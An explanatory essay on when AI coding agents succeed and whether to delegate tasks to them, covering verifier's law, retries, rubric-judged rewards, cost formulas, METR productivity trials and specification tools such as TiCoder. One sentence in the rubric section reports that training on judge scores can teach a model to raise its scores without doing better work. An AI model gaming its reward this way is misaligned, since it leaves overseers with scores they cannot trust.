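The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, arguing that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for such training, and the duplicates function has nearly all of them, while the game has almost none.

| Property | The duplicates function | An enjoyable game |
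|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the user has chosen a reading | No |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Half an hour of play |
| Checking many solutions at once is easy | Yes | Only with many players |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, with good tests | Ratings depend on the player |
| Solutions are easy to rank | By share of tests passed | Roughly, by average rating |

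Wei supports the rule by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which leaves few benchmarks of hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Calling the rule a "law" also suggests more precision than it has, since nobody has a unit for verifiability.

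Karpathy wrote in a short essay on verifiability the same year that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. The first condition excludes some tasks with clear results. Moving a company's live customer records to a new database either works or doesn't, but no model can try it 14,000 times on the real records. It has to practise on imitations, which may lack whatever makes the real records difficult to move.

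Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each curve predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on three of them: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's general index. The best fit on those three was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and were trained with more reinforcement learning. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

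Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. This is consistent with the rule but doesn't confirm it, because Epoch had no comparable measure for hard-to-check work. Models also began to use more computing power per answer at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup.

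The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though it consists of code that a program scores. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tasks that may be verifiable in themselves, like a coding job that comes with tests, from tasks that may only resemble training tasks with known answers. A user who asks for the duplicates function without supplying tests still benefits from the similar functions that models have practised on. WeirdML results are easy to score, but Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on tasks of that form. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

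### Mistakes that an agent can see

WeirdML allows a model five submissions and no outside tools. Most coding agents can run their code as often as they need to, which gives them a second advantage on checkable tasks. When a Python program crashes, the error message gives the line and the kind of error. A failing test shows the input, the expected output and the actual output. Either one narrows the search for the fault to a small part of the code, whereas a dull game can run without producing any error message.

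An agent can also write its own tests, but these help only if they cover cases the code might get wrong. Mehta and colleagues examined failed attempts on DeepSWE before training and found that most were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts left every existing feature working. They also found that, on tasks the model solved only after training, its earlier attempts had dropped a requirement, tested only cases that the code already handled, broken an existing feature without noticing, or relied on an unchecked assumption.

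After training, the model based its tests on the request instead of on its own code, and kept track of what had to keep working. It also needed fewer steps: the median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. The researchers read only pairs in which the trained model succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show how common each mistake was among all failures, or how many of these mistakes remain after training.

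Even a careful agent bases its tests on its own interpretation of the request, so if it has misunderstood the raffle organiser, its tests will still pass. The mistake becomes apparent only if the request, the surrounding code or the user contradicts that interpretation.

### Several attempts and a way to choose

When one attempt fails, a user can ask for more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

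1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is 89%. But a user who picks one of the ten at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a correct one, so the extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise which are correct.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) showed how large the gain could be by giving an open model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. Newer models do far better on a single attempt, so these figures are out of date, but they still show where the formula goes wrong. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Many issues must have had a chance close to zero, so asking again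 doesn't help with them.

Brown and colleagues counted successes with the benchmark's own tests. A user's check is usually less reliable and will sometimes accept a wrong result, which is a false pass. Suppose the check accepts every right result and a share f of the wrong ones, and the user keeps asking until it accepts something. The chance that the accepted result is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

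If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2) and the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad results, an accepted result has a 96% chance of being good. That chance falls to 71% if the check accepts 10% of bad results, and to 33% if it accepts half of them. Further attempts cannot raise these figures, because they produce more false passes along with more successes.

An exact check makes very large searches worthwhile. Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate programs and keeps improving the ones that score best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size without overlap. A program can measure every candidate exactly, so the system can safely discard nearly everything it produces.

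Where no adequate tests exist, developers can use another model to choose among proposed changes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) compares several ways to do this for coding agents. In one, a model reads the record of a finished attempt and predicts, without running the code, whether it solved the issue. In another, a model inspects the issue and the codebase, writes criteria for that particular fix, and grades each proposed change against them. These methods still only predict whether a change works, so they can pass one that doesn't.

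The user can also choose among several results, which works well for open-ended tasks when each result takes little time to judge. Someone who needs an icon can look at ten in a minute and pick the one they like, but choosing among ten games would take an afternoon or more. Unlike a test, the user's choice draws on what they want, including preferences they couldn't have put into words beforehand.

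### Decisions that the request leaves open

A request for an enjoyable game doesn't specify the controls, the difficulty, the level length, what happens when the player loses, or the art style. The assistant has to decide all of these, and the user may care about any of them. If there are k such decisions, and each matches the user's wish with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all of them match is 0.9^k.

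If a check reveals each wrong choice, the assistant can try once more, again with a 90% chance of being right. A decision then stays wrong only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance that all k decisions end up right becomes 0.99^k.

| Open decisions | All match at first | All match after one retry of each wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
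| 20 | 12% | 82% |

When a task involves 20 decisions, an assistant that gets each one right nine times in ten will usually produce something the user wants to change. On average, 18 of the 20 decisions will match what the user wanted, so the result will look mostly right. Retrying helps a lot, but only if there is a way to find out which choices were wrong. Tests can show this for requirements that somebody wrote down. For the other decisions, the user has to look at the result and say what to change.

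Independence is a strong assumption, because real decisions tend to go right or wrong together. If the assistant correctly guesses that the game is for small children, it will probably also choose suitable controls, difficulty and pictures. If a single misunderstanding causes all the mistakes, every choice matches what the user wanted 90% of the time, however many choices there are. If mistakes never coincide, one of ten decisions will always be wrong. The chance that all 20 decisions match could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

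A less extreme example shows that the correlation mainly benefits users with typical tastes. Suppose half of users have typical tastes, which the assistant matches 98% of the time on each decision, and half have unusual ones, which it matches 82% of the time. The average is still 90%. Over 20 decisions, the assistant satisfies a typical user completely 67% of the time and an unusual user 2% of the time. The overall rate is 34%, nearly three times the figure in the table, but almost all of the successes go to typical users. Users with unusual needs can therefore expect results well below any published average.

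Retries are not independent either. An assistant told only that a choice was wrong may make a similar choice again. If its second try succeeds half the time, each decision has a 95% chance of ending up right, and the chance that all 20 are right is 36% instead of 82%. If the user says what they wanted, the retry should nearly always work.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can create a reward for open-ended work by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a good result, and having another language model score each attempt against it. One criterion for the game might be that a new player can finish the first level without instructions. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, using a model to write criteria for each issue, such as which functions the fix should change and whether the agent avoids repeating unhelpful checks.

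Training on such scores works to some extent. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small open model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each. On 81 of these prompts, which were held out from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain looks somewhat larger than it was because it comes from the best of ten versions saved during training, chosen using the same 81 prompts. The score on the training prompts peaked during the third pass through the data and then declined.

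A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every attempt meets can't separate better attempts from worse ones. Similarly, a test that all eight attempts pass has no effect on training. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the criteria during training. On scripts for three types of video, the version that targeted flaws in the model's output beat fixed rubrics by an average of 3.82 points. The method also helped with other kinds of writing.

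The judge can be cheap to run, at about $12 for the whole *Autorubric* experiment, but good criteria can be expensive. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the cost of having experts write criteria for medical questions is prohibitive, and has a model research the subject and write them instead. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), training on separate scores for each response can also teach a model to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work, and the paper recommends comparing responses in pairs.

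Rubrics seem to help most where they supplement an existing check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined rubrics with tests on coding tasks. At each stage of an attempt, the model proposed several ways to continue, and a judge chose one using four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding careless errors. The researchers then used the tests to decide whether the finished attempt was good enough to train on. The resulting model passed more tests than one trained on examples selected by the tests alone.

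When training relies on tests alone, an agent that repeats the same command or looks for files that don't exist can still pass, so training doesn't discourage those habits. A methodical attempt that fails because of one small slip also gets the same score, zero, as a chaotic one. But the judge in this experiment could see the correct fix when it chose, and there is no equivalent correct answer for a task like making an enjoyable game.

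A rubric is also a written specification, so like a test, it can differ from what the user meant. It may still be much better than no reward at all. The published gains are modest and mostly concern writing and following instructions, rather than whole programs with many open decisions.

### Other explanations for the difference

Models have also improved at tasks that are hard to check, which might not be expected if training on checkable rewards mattered as much as verifier's law implies. The evaluations that models design for METR, for example, have improved within a year. Rubrics may account for some of this, and skills may also carry over from one kind of work to another. Mehta and colleagues report that when their group earlier trained a model on long office tasks that involved no programming, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Keeping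 track of many requirements is useful in both office work and programming. Verifier's law is therefore more convincing as a claim about which abilities improve fastest than about which can improve at all.

OpenAI's figures suggest that open-ended tasks succeed less often partly because they also tend to be longer and need more background knowledge. Serving code is fairly easy to check, since a program can measure its speed and cost and compare its output with a reference. But OpenAI's agents still usually failed at it or needed help, presumably because they didn't fully know the system around it. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare how agents do on the same jobs with and without tests.

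A loose request is easier than a precise one in one way, because more answers are acceptable. Wei mentions the question "Name a Dutch soccer player", which has thousands of right answers, whereas a question about one particular match has only one. A user who would be happy with any pleasant game leaves the assistant as many decisions as a user with a particular game in mind, but cares about far fewer of them. The k in the calculation should count only the decisions that the user would want changed if they came out wrong. A user who cares about 2 of the 20 decisions has an 81% chance of being satisfied at the first attempt.

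### Forecasts for tasks that nobody has measured

The table applies the four causes to some examples. The forecasts are inferences from the evidence above, and no one has tested them.

| Task | Similar tasks in training | Mistakes visible during the work | A way to choose between attempts | Open decisions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a date library into another programming language, with its existing tests | Many, with exact rewards | Yes | The tests | Few | Good, even if the job is long |
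| Fix a fault that appears once a week on a live server | Many, but mostly with faults that are easy to reproduce | Rarely | A week of waiting per attempt | Few | Poor |
| Draw an icon for a menu | Some, with weak rewards | Only if the file won't open | The user, in a minute | Several | Good after a few attempts |
| Make an enjoyable game | Some, with rewards for running rather than for enjoyment | Crashes only | Hours of play | Many | A working game that needs several rounds of changes |

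The server fault has the clearest specification of the four tasks, since everyone agrees that the fault should stop, but an agent's chance of fixing it is poor. If somebody finds a way to trigger the fault in a few seconds, the agent can test each change, and a user can compare several fixes within minutes. The chance of success is then nearly as good as it is for the date library.

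## Deciding whether to hand a task over

Whether to use an assistant depends on how often it succeeds, how long the user spends describing the task and checking the result, and what happens when a wrong result gets through. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save its user time if the task is quick to describe and the result is quick to check. If checking is slow or an undetected error would do serious damage, even an agent that usually succeeds may not be worth using.

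### Five questions to ask in order

1. Can the user state the wanted result? Examples, a rule or a comparison with an existing program will do. If the user would only recognise a good result on seeing it, the first job to hand over is a rough version to react to.
2. Can someone check the result, and how long would that take? The answer has two parts, the minutes a check takes and the share of wrong results it would miss.
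3. How much unwritten context does the task need? The user has to write down whatever the assistant can't find in the code, or accept a lower chance of success.
4. How long would the task take the user? This is the time at stake, and longer tasks also fail more often.
5. What would an unnoticed error cost, and can anyone undo it? A bad change that one command reverses is cheap even if it is embarrassing. A wrong payment to a thousand customers isn't.

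The first question comes before the others because its answer can change the task, and therefore all the other answers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) has a longer list, of eleven task characteristics, that covers most of the same ground. It puts particular weight on whether an action is reversible. Drafting an email can be undone, but sending it, deleting a database or making a financial trade cannot. The paper also points out that a task needing a lot of context exposes more private information to whoever does it, which may rule out delegation even when it would save a lot of time.

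### The expected cost

These answers provide the numbers for an estimate. Let s be the time to specify the task, c the time to check the result, and H the time to do the task oneself. Let p be the success rate, which the user can estimate from the task's kind and length as described earlier. Let m be the share of failures that the user misses when checking, and L the loss from an unnoticed failure, converted into minutes.

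The user spends s and c whatever happens. If the attempt fails and the check catches it, the user does the task by hand, which costs H. If the attempt fails and the check misses it, the user pays L. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

s + c + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mL

and delegating pays when this is less than H.

Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to specify and 30 to check, and the assistant succeeds 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for tasks of about that length. If the check catches every failure and the user then does the task by hand, delegating takes an average of 15 + 30 + 0.54 × 180, or about 142 minutes. That saves 38 minutes on average, even though most attempts fail. With a perfect check, delegating saves time whenever s + c < pH, where s is the time to specify the task, c the time to check the result, p the success rate and H the time to do the task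 by hand. In this example, any success rate above 25% is high enough.

Now suppose the check misses 30% of failures, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix. The expected time rises to about 210 minutes, and the user would do better to write the code by hand.

| Success rate | Failures missed | Expected cost in minutes (180 by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | None | 142 |
| 46% | 10% | 165 |
| 46% | 30% | 210 |
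| 61% | 30% | 164 |
| 68% | 30% | 143 |

For this task, reducing the share of failures that the check misses from 30% to 10% helps as much as raising the success rate from 46% to 61%. The quality of the check can matter more than the success rate, and it is usually easier for a user to improve. At a 46% success rate, delegating the task is worthwhile as long as the check misses fewer than one failure in six.

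### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that the user's own work is free of errors, which favours doing the task by hand. Suppose 5% of the user's own results contain an unnoticed fault that takes up the same ten hours. Doing the task then takes 210 minutes on average instead of 180. Delegating also takes longer, about 222 minutes, because the user redoes some of the failed attempts and can make errors there too. The gap shrinks from 30 minutes to 12 and closes when the user's own error rate reaches about 8%.

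The formula also assumes that when a model's attempt fails review, the expert redoes the task from scratch. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, made the same assumption when estimating how much time models could save experts. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, so trying the model once and redoing the task if it failed gave a speedup of 1.12. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first made the expert slower. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated GPT-5's speedup without this assumption. If every failed draft needed only a trivial fix, the speedup would be about 3.6, and a better model couldn't raise it much because the expert would still have to review everything.

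Some failures are too serious to judge by their average cost. Graders called roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes. When L could be large enough to end a business, a small expected cost is not enough reason to hand the task over, and the user should first find a way to make the action reversible.

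The comparison with H makes sense only if the user would otherwise do the task themselves. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Others described jobs they would have put off or passed to someone else. If the check catches a failure on such a job, nobody redoes the work. In the example, spending 45 minutes on specifying and checking gives the user a 46% chance of a result. With a perfect check, delegating is therefore worthwhile if the result is worth at least 98 minutes of the user's time.

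Specifying and checking are also spread over several stages of the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent what to correct, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. Updating instructions takes time on the current task but saves time on the next, so a user who expects many similar tasks should accept a higher s on the first.

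### How long to check

A longer check misses fewer failures, so c and m aren't independent. Lijo borrows a model from search theory in which the chance of missing a fault after checking for V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find a fault when there is one. A 30-minute check that misses 30% of failures implies a κ of about 25 minutes.

With that κ, the check that minimizes total time for the three-hour task lasts about 55 minutes and misses 11% of failures. The total falls from 210 minutes to 192, which is still more than 180, so checking for longer doesn't make this task worth handing over. If good tests or a clearer summary of the changes halved κ, the best check would take 36 minutes and the total would fall to about 161.

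In this model, a user who always checks for the optimal length of time lets through wrong results at a rate of κ / (L − H), about 6% of tasks here, regardless of how often the assistant fails. A better assistant lets the user check for less time, but the finished work is no more reliable until the assistant's own failure rate drops below 6%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 6%, the user would need to check about 50 results on this kind of task and find no failures.

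Real checking won't follow an exponential curve exactly, but Lijo's prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse holds for any curve. Lijo tested it on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked every brief and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, it left 29 of 40 briefs unchecked, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. The experiment used a single model, so it is only weak evidence about people, but a user who overestimates p is also tempted to check too little.

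### Four tasks

The estimates in the table are invented, in minutes, to show how the answers to the five questions combine.

| Task | s | c | H | p | m | L | Cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date parser with examples | 10 | 5 | 60 | 90% | 10% | 300 | 23 |
| Library upgrade | 10 | 40 | 240 | 60% | 15% | 480 | 160 |
| The same upgrade, when nobody can reverse it | 10 | 40 | 240 | 60% | 15% | 2,400 | 276 |
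| Payment rule, from one sentence | 5 | 15 | 105 | 50% | 50% | 3,000 | 796 |
| Payment rule, after asking what it means | 50 | 30 | 105 | 95% | 10% | 3,000 | 100 |
| New product's interface, all at once | 60 | 240 | 2,400 | 5% | 30% | 4,800 | 3,264 |
| One rough screen of that interface | 10 | 10 | 240 | 30% | 0% | 0 | 188 |

The date parser, which turns text such as "3 March 2026" into a date, is easy to hand over, even to a much weaker assistant. The user has forty example inputs with the right answers. These examples cover most of what the user wants and take seconds to run, and the task needs hardly any context. The examples should include 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

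The library upgrade requires the project to work with a new version of code it depends on. The goal is easy to state, because everything should behave as before, and the existing tests check much of it. People already delegate a lot of this work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that dependency management, which includes such upgrades, is among the tasks that agents most often support. If something breaks, the team can go back to the old version. But some upgrades convert stored data into a form that the old version can't read. In the table, this raises L fivefold and reverses the decision, even though the code is the same. The user's time may be best spent making a backup and practising how to restore it.

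The payment rule is "customers who cancel within 14 days get their money back". It leaves open whether the 14 days start at the order or the delivery, whether the refund includes postage, and what happens to a discount on items the customer keeps. These gaps make the task hard to get right, even though it looks like the easiest of the four because the code might be only twenty lines long. With seven such decisions and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is roughly the 50% shown in the table. Tests based on the same rule would miss many of the mistakes, which would affect other people's money.

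Spending 45 minutes with whoever owns the rule cuts the time for delegating from 796 minutes to 100. A careful programmer would have to ask the same questions, so H also includes those 45 minutes, and delegating saves only five minutes. A careless programmer who coded straight from the sentence would make the same mistakes as the assistant. For this task, whether someone asks the questions matters much more than who writes the code.

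Nobody can state in advance what the new product's interface should be like, so the procedure stops at the first question. Handing over the whole week's work probably isn't worthwhile. The user could still hand over one rough screen, because they can judge it in ten minutes and no other work depends on it yet. The 188-minute figure applies if the user redraws a rejected screen by hand, but most people would ask for another one, having learned something about what they want.

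### METR's trial with experienced developers

People seem to be bad at estimating these quantities for their own work. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. The tasks took two hours on average, and when AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

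The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Instead, AI increased the developers' time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

When AI was allowed, the developers could still choose task by task whether to use it, and on average they chose badly. Screen recordings show them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, which made H small, and much of what they knew was not written down, which made s large or p low. The formula would predict little benefit under these conditions. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, developers wrote a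 simple web server against tests they could see, and those with an assistant finished 56% faster.

Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is measured. A typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%. The study had only 16 developers, and a more cautious method gives an interval for the 19% figure that just includes zero. Because no developer did the same task both with and without AI, the data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average result is therefore not a reason to avoid delegating a well-chosen task.

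### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

The tools in that trial are now far out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported on it in February 2026. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI probably sped developers up by then, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much. METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

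The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, submits to a trial six that AI shortens by 4%, and holds back four that AI would cut in half. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the saving across all ten tasks would be 22%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and arrives at a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall in the raw data. The correction deliberately uses assumptions that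 favour a high figure, so it shows only how large the bias could be.

Measuring time had also become harder, because developers running several agents worked on something else while they waited. An agent that runs for an hour may take ten minutes of its user's attention, and s and c should include only those ten minutes.

A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, November 30, 2026), gave everyone the same task, so participants did not choose their own. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had an assistant, so the result measures the gain from a newer model, not the gain over working alone. The task also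 had an exact check, the script's running time.

### Speed, value and other people's time

Self-reported gains are much larger. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that is nice to have. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

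Saving one person time may also create work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. With agents, code reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. A developer who counts only their own time will set c too low if a colleague does the checking.

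A user can test their estimates by writing down s, c and H before each task and comparing them with the time actually taken. For work with agents, METR estimated the human time in a February 2026 note by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message, though this misses time spent reading the result without typing. Flipping a coin to decide whether to hand over each borderline task would give a fairer comparison, but it would reveal only large effects. Lijo calculates that even with METR's 246 tasks, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks.

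## Turning a request into a specification

The refund rule's one sentence left about seven decisions open, so it became worth delegating only after 45 minutes with the person who owned it. From requests like this, Lahiri argues that assistants write code faster than people can review it, and that mistakes are harder to spot because the code usually looks right. Test runners and proof tools could do much of the checking, but they need a specification to check against, and most software doesn't have one. Lahiri concludes that reliable code depends less on better code generation than on better ways of stating what the code should do.

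*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing requirements matter, using 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An attempt succeeded only if the finished software passed every acceptance test. The model GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded at 6% of the jobs when it had only the client's incomplete request, and at 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 71%. Complete requirements therefore removed about 70% of the failures, and the models couldn't do the remaining jobs even with them.

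The 5% and 6% are probably too low. The tests run the software with a fixed command and require a fixed output format, so an agent that picks a different format fails even if a real client would have been happy with it. Lahiri still seems right that specification is the larger problem on jobs like these, though coding ability is clearly also a problem.

### From tests to domain-specific languages

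Lahiri calls the remedy intent formalization, which means translating what the user wants into specifications a machine can check. It covers four kinds of specification, from partial to complete. In the first three rows of the table, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, and the user wants each shared number listed only once.

| Kind | Example | Cost | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
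| Test | [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2] | Very little, once somebody has thought of the input | A wrong result on that input |
| Code contract | After every run, the program checks that its result contains each shared number once and nothing else | A few lines of ordinary code and some running time | A wrong result on any input that comes up in use |
| Logical contract | The same condition for all possible lists, in a language such as Dafny | A specialised language and a program verifier | A wrong result on any possible input, before the program runs |
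| Domain-specific language | A description of a network message format, from which a tool generates the code that reads such messages | Building the language and its generator, which work for one field only | Any difference between the code and the description |

Tests and code contracts work in any common programming language, so most users can start there. One level can also help check another. For example, a user who has approved [2] as the answer for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] can check whether a contract allows that answer.

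A domain-specific language gives the strongest guarantee. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which uses AI to turn the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of message formats. A verified compiler then generates the program that reads the messages. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. But if a description doesn't match the standard, the generated program will have the same error.

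### Finding the inputs on which programs disagree

It takes a second to say whether [2] is the right answer, but much longer to think of trying a list with repeats in it. TiCoder, a method that Lahiri helped to develop, finds such inputs by comparing several programs written for the same request. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

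1. A language model writes many programs for the request, and many tests, each with an input and a guess at the right output.
2. The computer runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. For each test, TiCoder divides the smaller of the two groups, passing and failing, by the larger. The test with the highest score splits the programs most evenly.
4. The user sees that test and says whether the output is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the function was never supposed to handle such an input.
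5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer and goes back to step 3.
6. After a set number of questions, the user gets the surviving programs in ranked order, along with the approved tests.

Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". Suppose the model has written these four programs:

| Program | [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [3,1] and [1,3] |
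|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every number in the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] |
| Pair off matching copies | [2,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] |
| Keep one copy of each, in the first list's order | [2,3] | [2] | [3,1] |
| Keep one copy of each, sorted | [2,3] | [2] | [1,3] |

A test that expects [2,3] from the first pair of lists scores 0, because all four programs pass it. A test that expects [2,2] from the second pair scores 1, because two programs pass and two fail. The user in Lahiri's example rejects [2,2], which removes the two programs that keep repeats. The remaining two differ only in the order of their results. A test that expects [1,3] from the third pair scored only 1/3 at the start, but it now splits the remaining two programs evenly, so the user's answer leaves one program.

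If every question halves the number of candidates, five questions can distinguish 32 behaviours. Some questions are wasted, though. In one case, the highest-scoring test gave an empty list to a function not meant to receive one. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The only sensible answer was "undefined", which doesn't rule out any program.

Most of the benefit of asking the user questions comes from the first one. Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on a set of short Python problems, using the reference solution to answer questions in place of a user. A version of GPT-4 got 67% of the problems right without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. These figures are an upper limit for that model, since a reference solution never gives a wrong answer. In an earlier version, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022),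 it took an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

### A trial with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method with 15 people. The study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them all professional developers. Participants did three tasks, each with a different assistant. A task came with five programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had to say which one, if any, was correct.

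With the ordinary assistant, which just showed the five programs, participants were right 40% of the time. With the second assistant, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, which removed one or two faulty programs, and were then right 84% of the time. Their reported mental effort fell from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale, and they took no longer. Removing programs can't explain all of the improvement, because a random guess among the remaining three or four would be right only 25 to 33% of the time. Presumably participants also learned from the tests what to look for.

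The third assistant asked participants to type in the expected output. They were right 64% of the time, which isn't a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply it wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so users need to be able to skip a question. People might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had suggested it.

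The trial was small, and its conditions suited the method. The functions were short, the researchers chose tests that would catch some of the faults, and participants knew what the function was supposed to do but couldn't edit the request or the code. The trial provides good evidence that a few well-chosen examples help people judge short programs, but little evidence that they would help with an agent's changes to a dozen files. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough alternative programs takes much more computation for larger pieces of code.

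### Postconditions written from comments

An approved test covers one input, while a postcondition covers all of them. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can write useful postconditions from code comments. The study used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that includes the code before and after each fix. GPT-4 and the smaller StarChat wrote ten postconditions for each function, once from the comments alone and once with the faulty code as well. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held on the repaired code in every test and failed on the faulty code in at least one.

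Across both models and both kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. The best combination, GPT-4 with the faulty code in the prompt, caught 47 bugs (9%). One of the bugs was in a function that wraps help text. The function's comment gave the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4 turned this into the condition that no line may be longer than that width, and the faulty code violated it.

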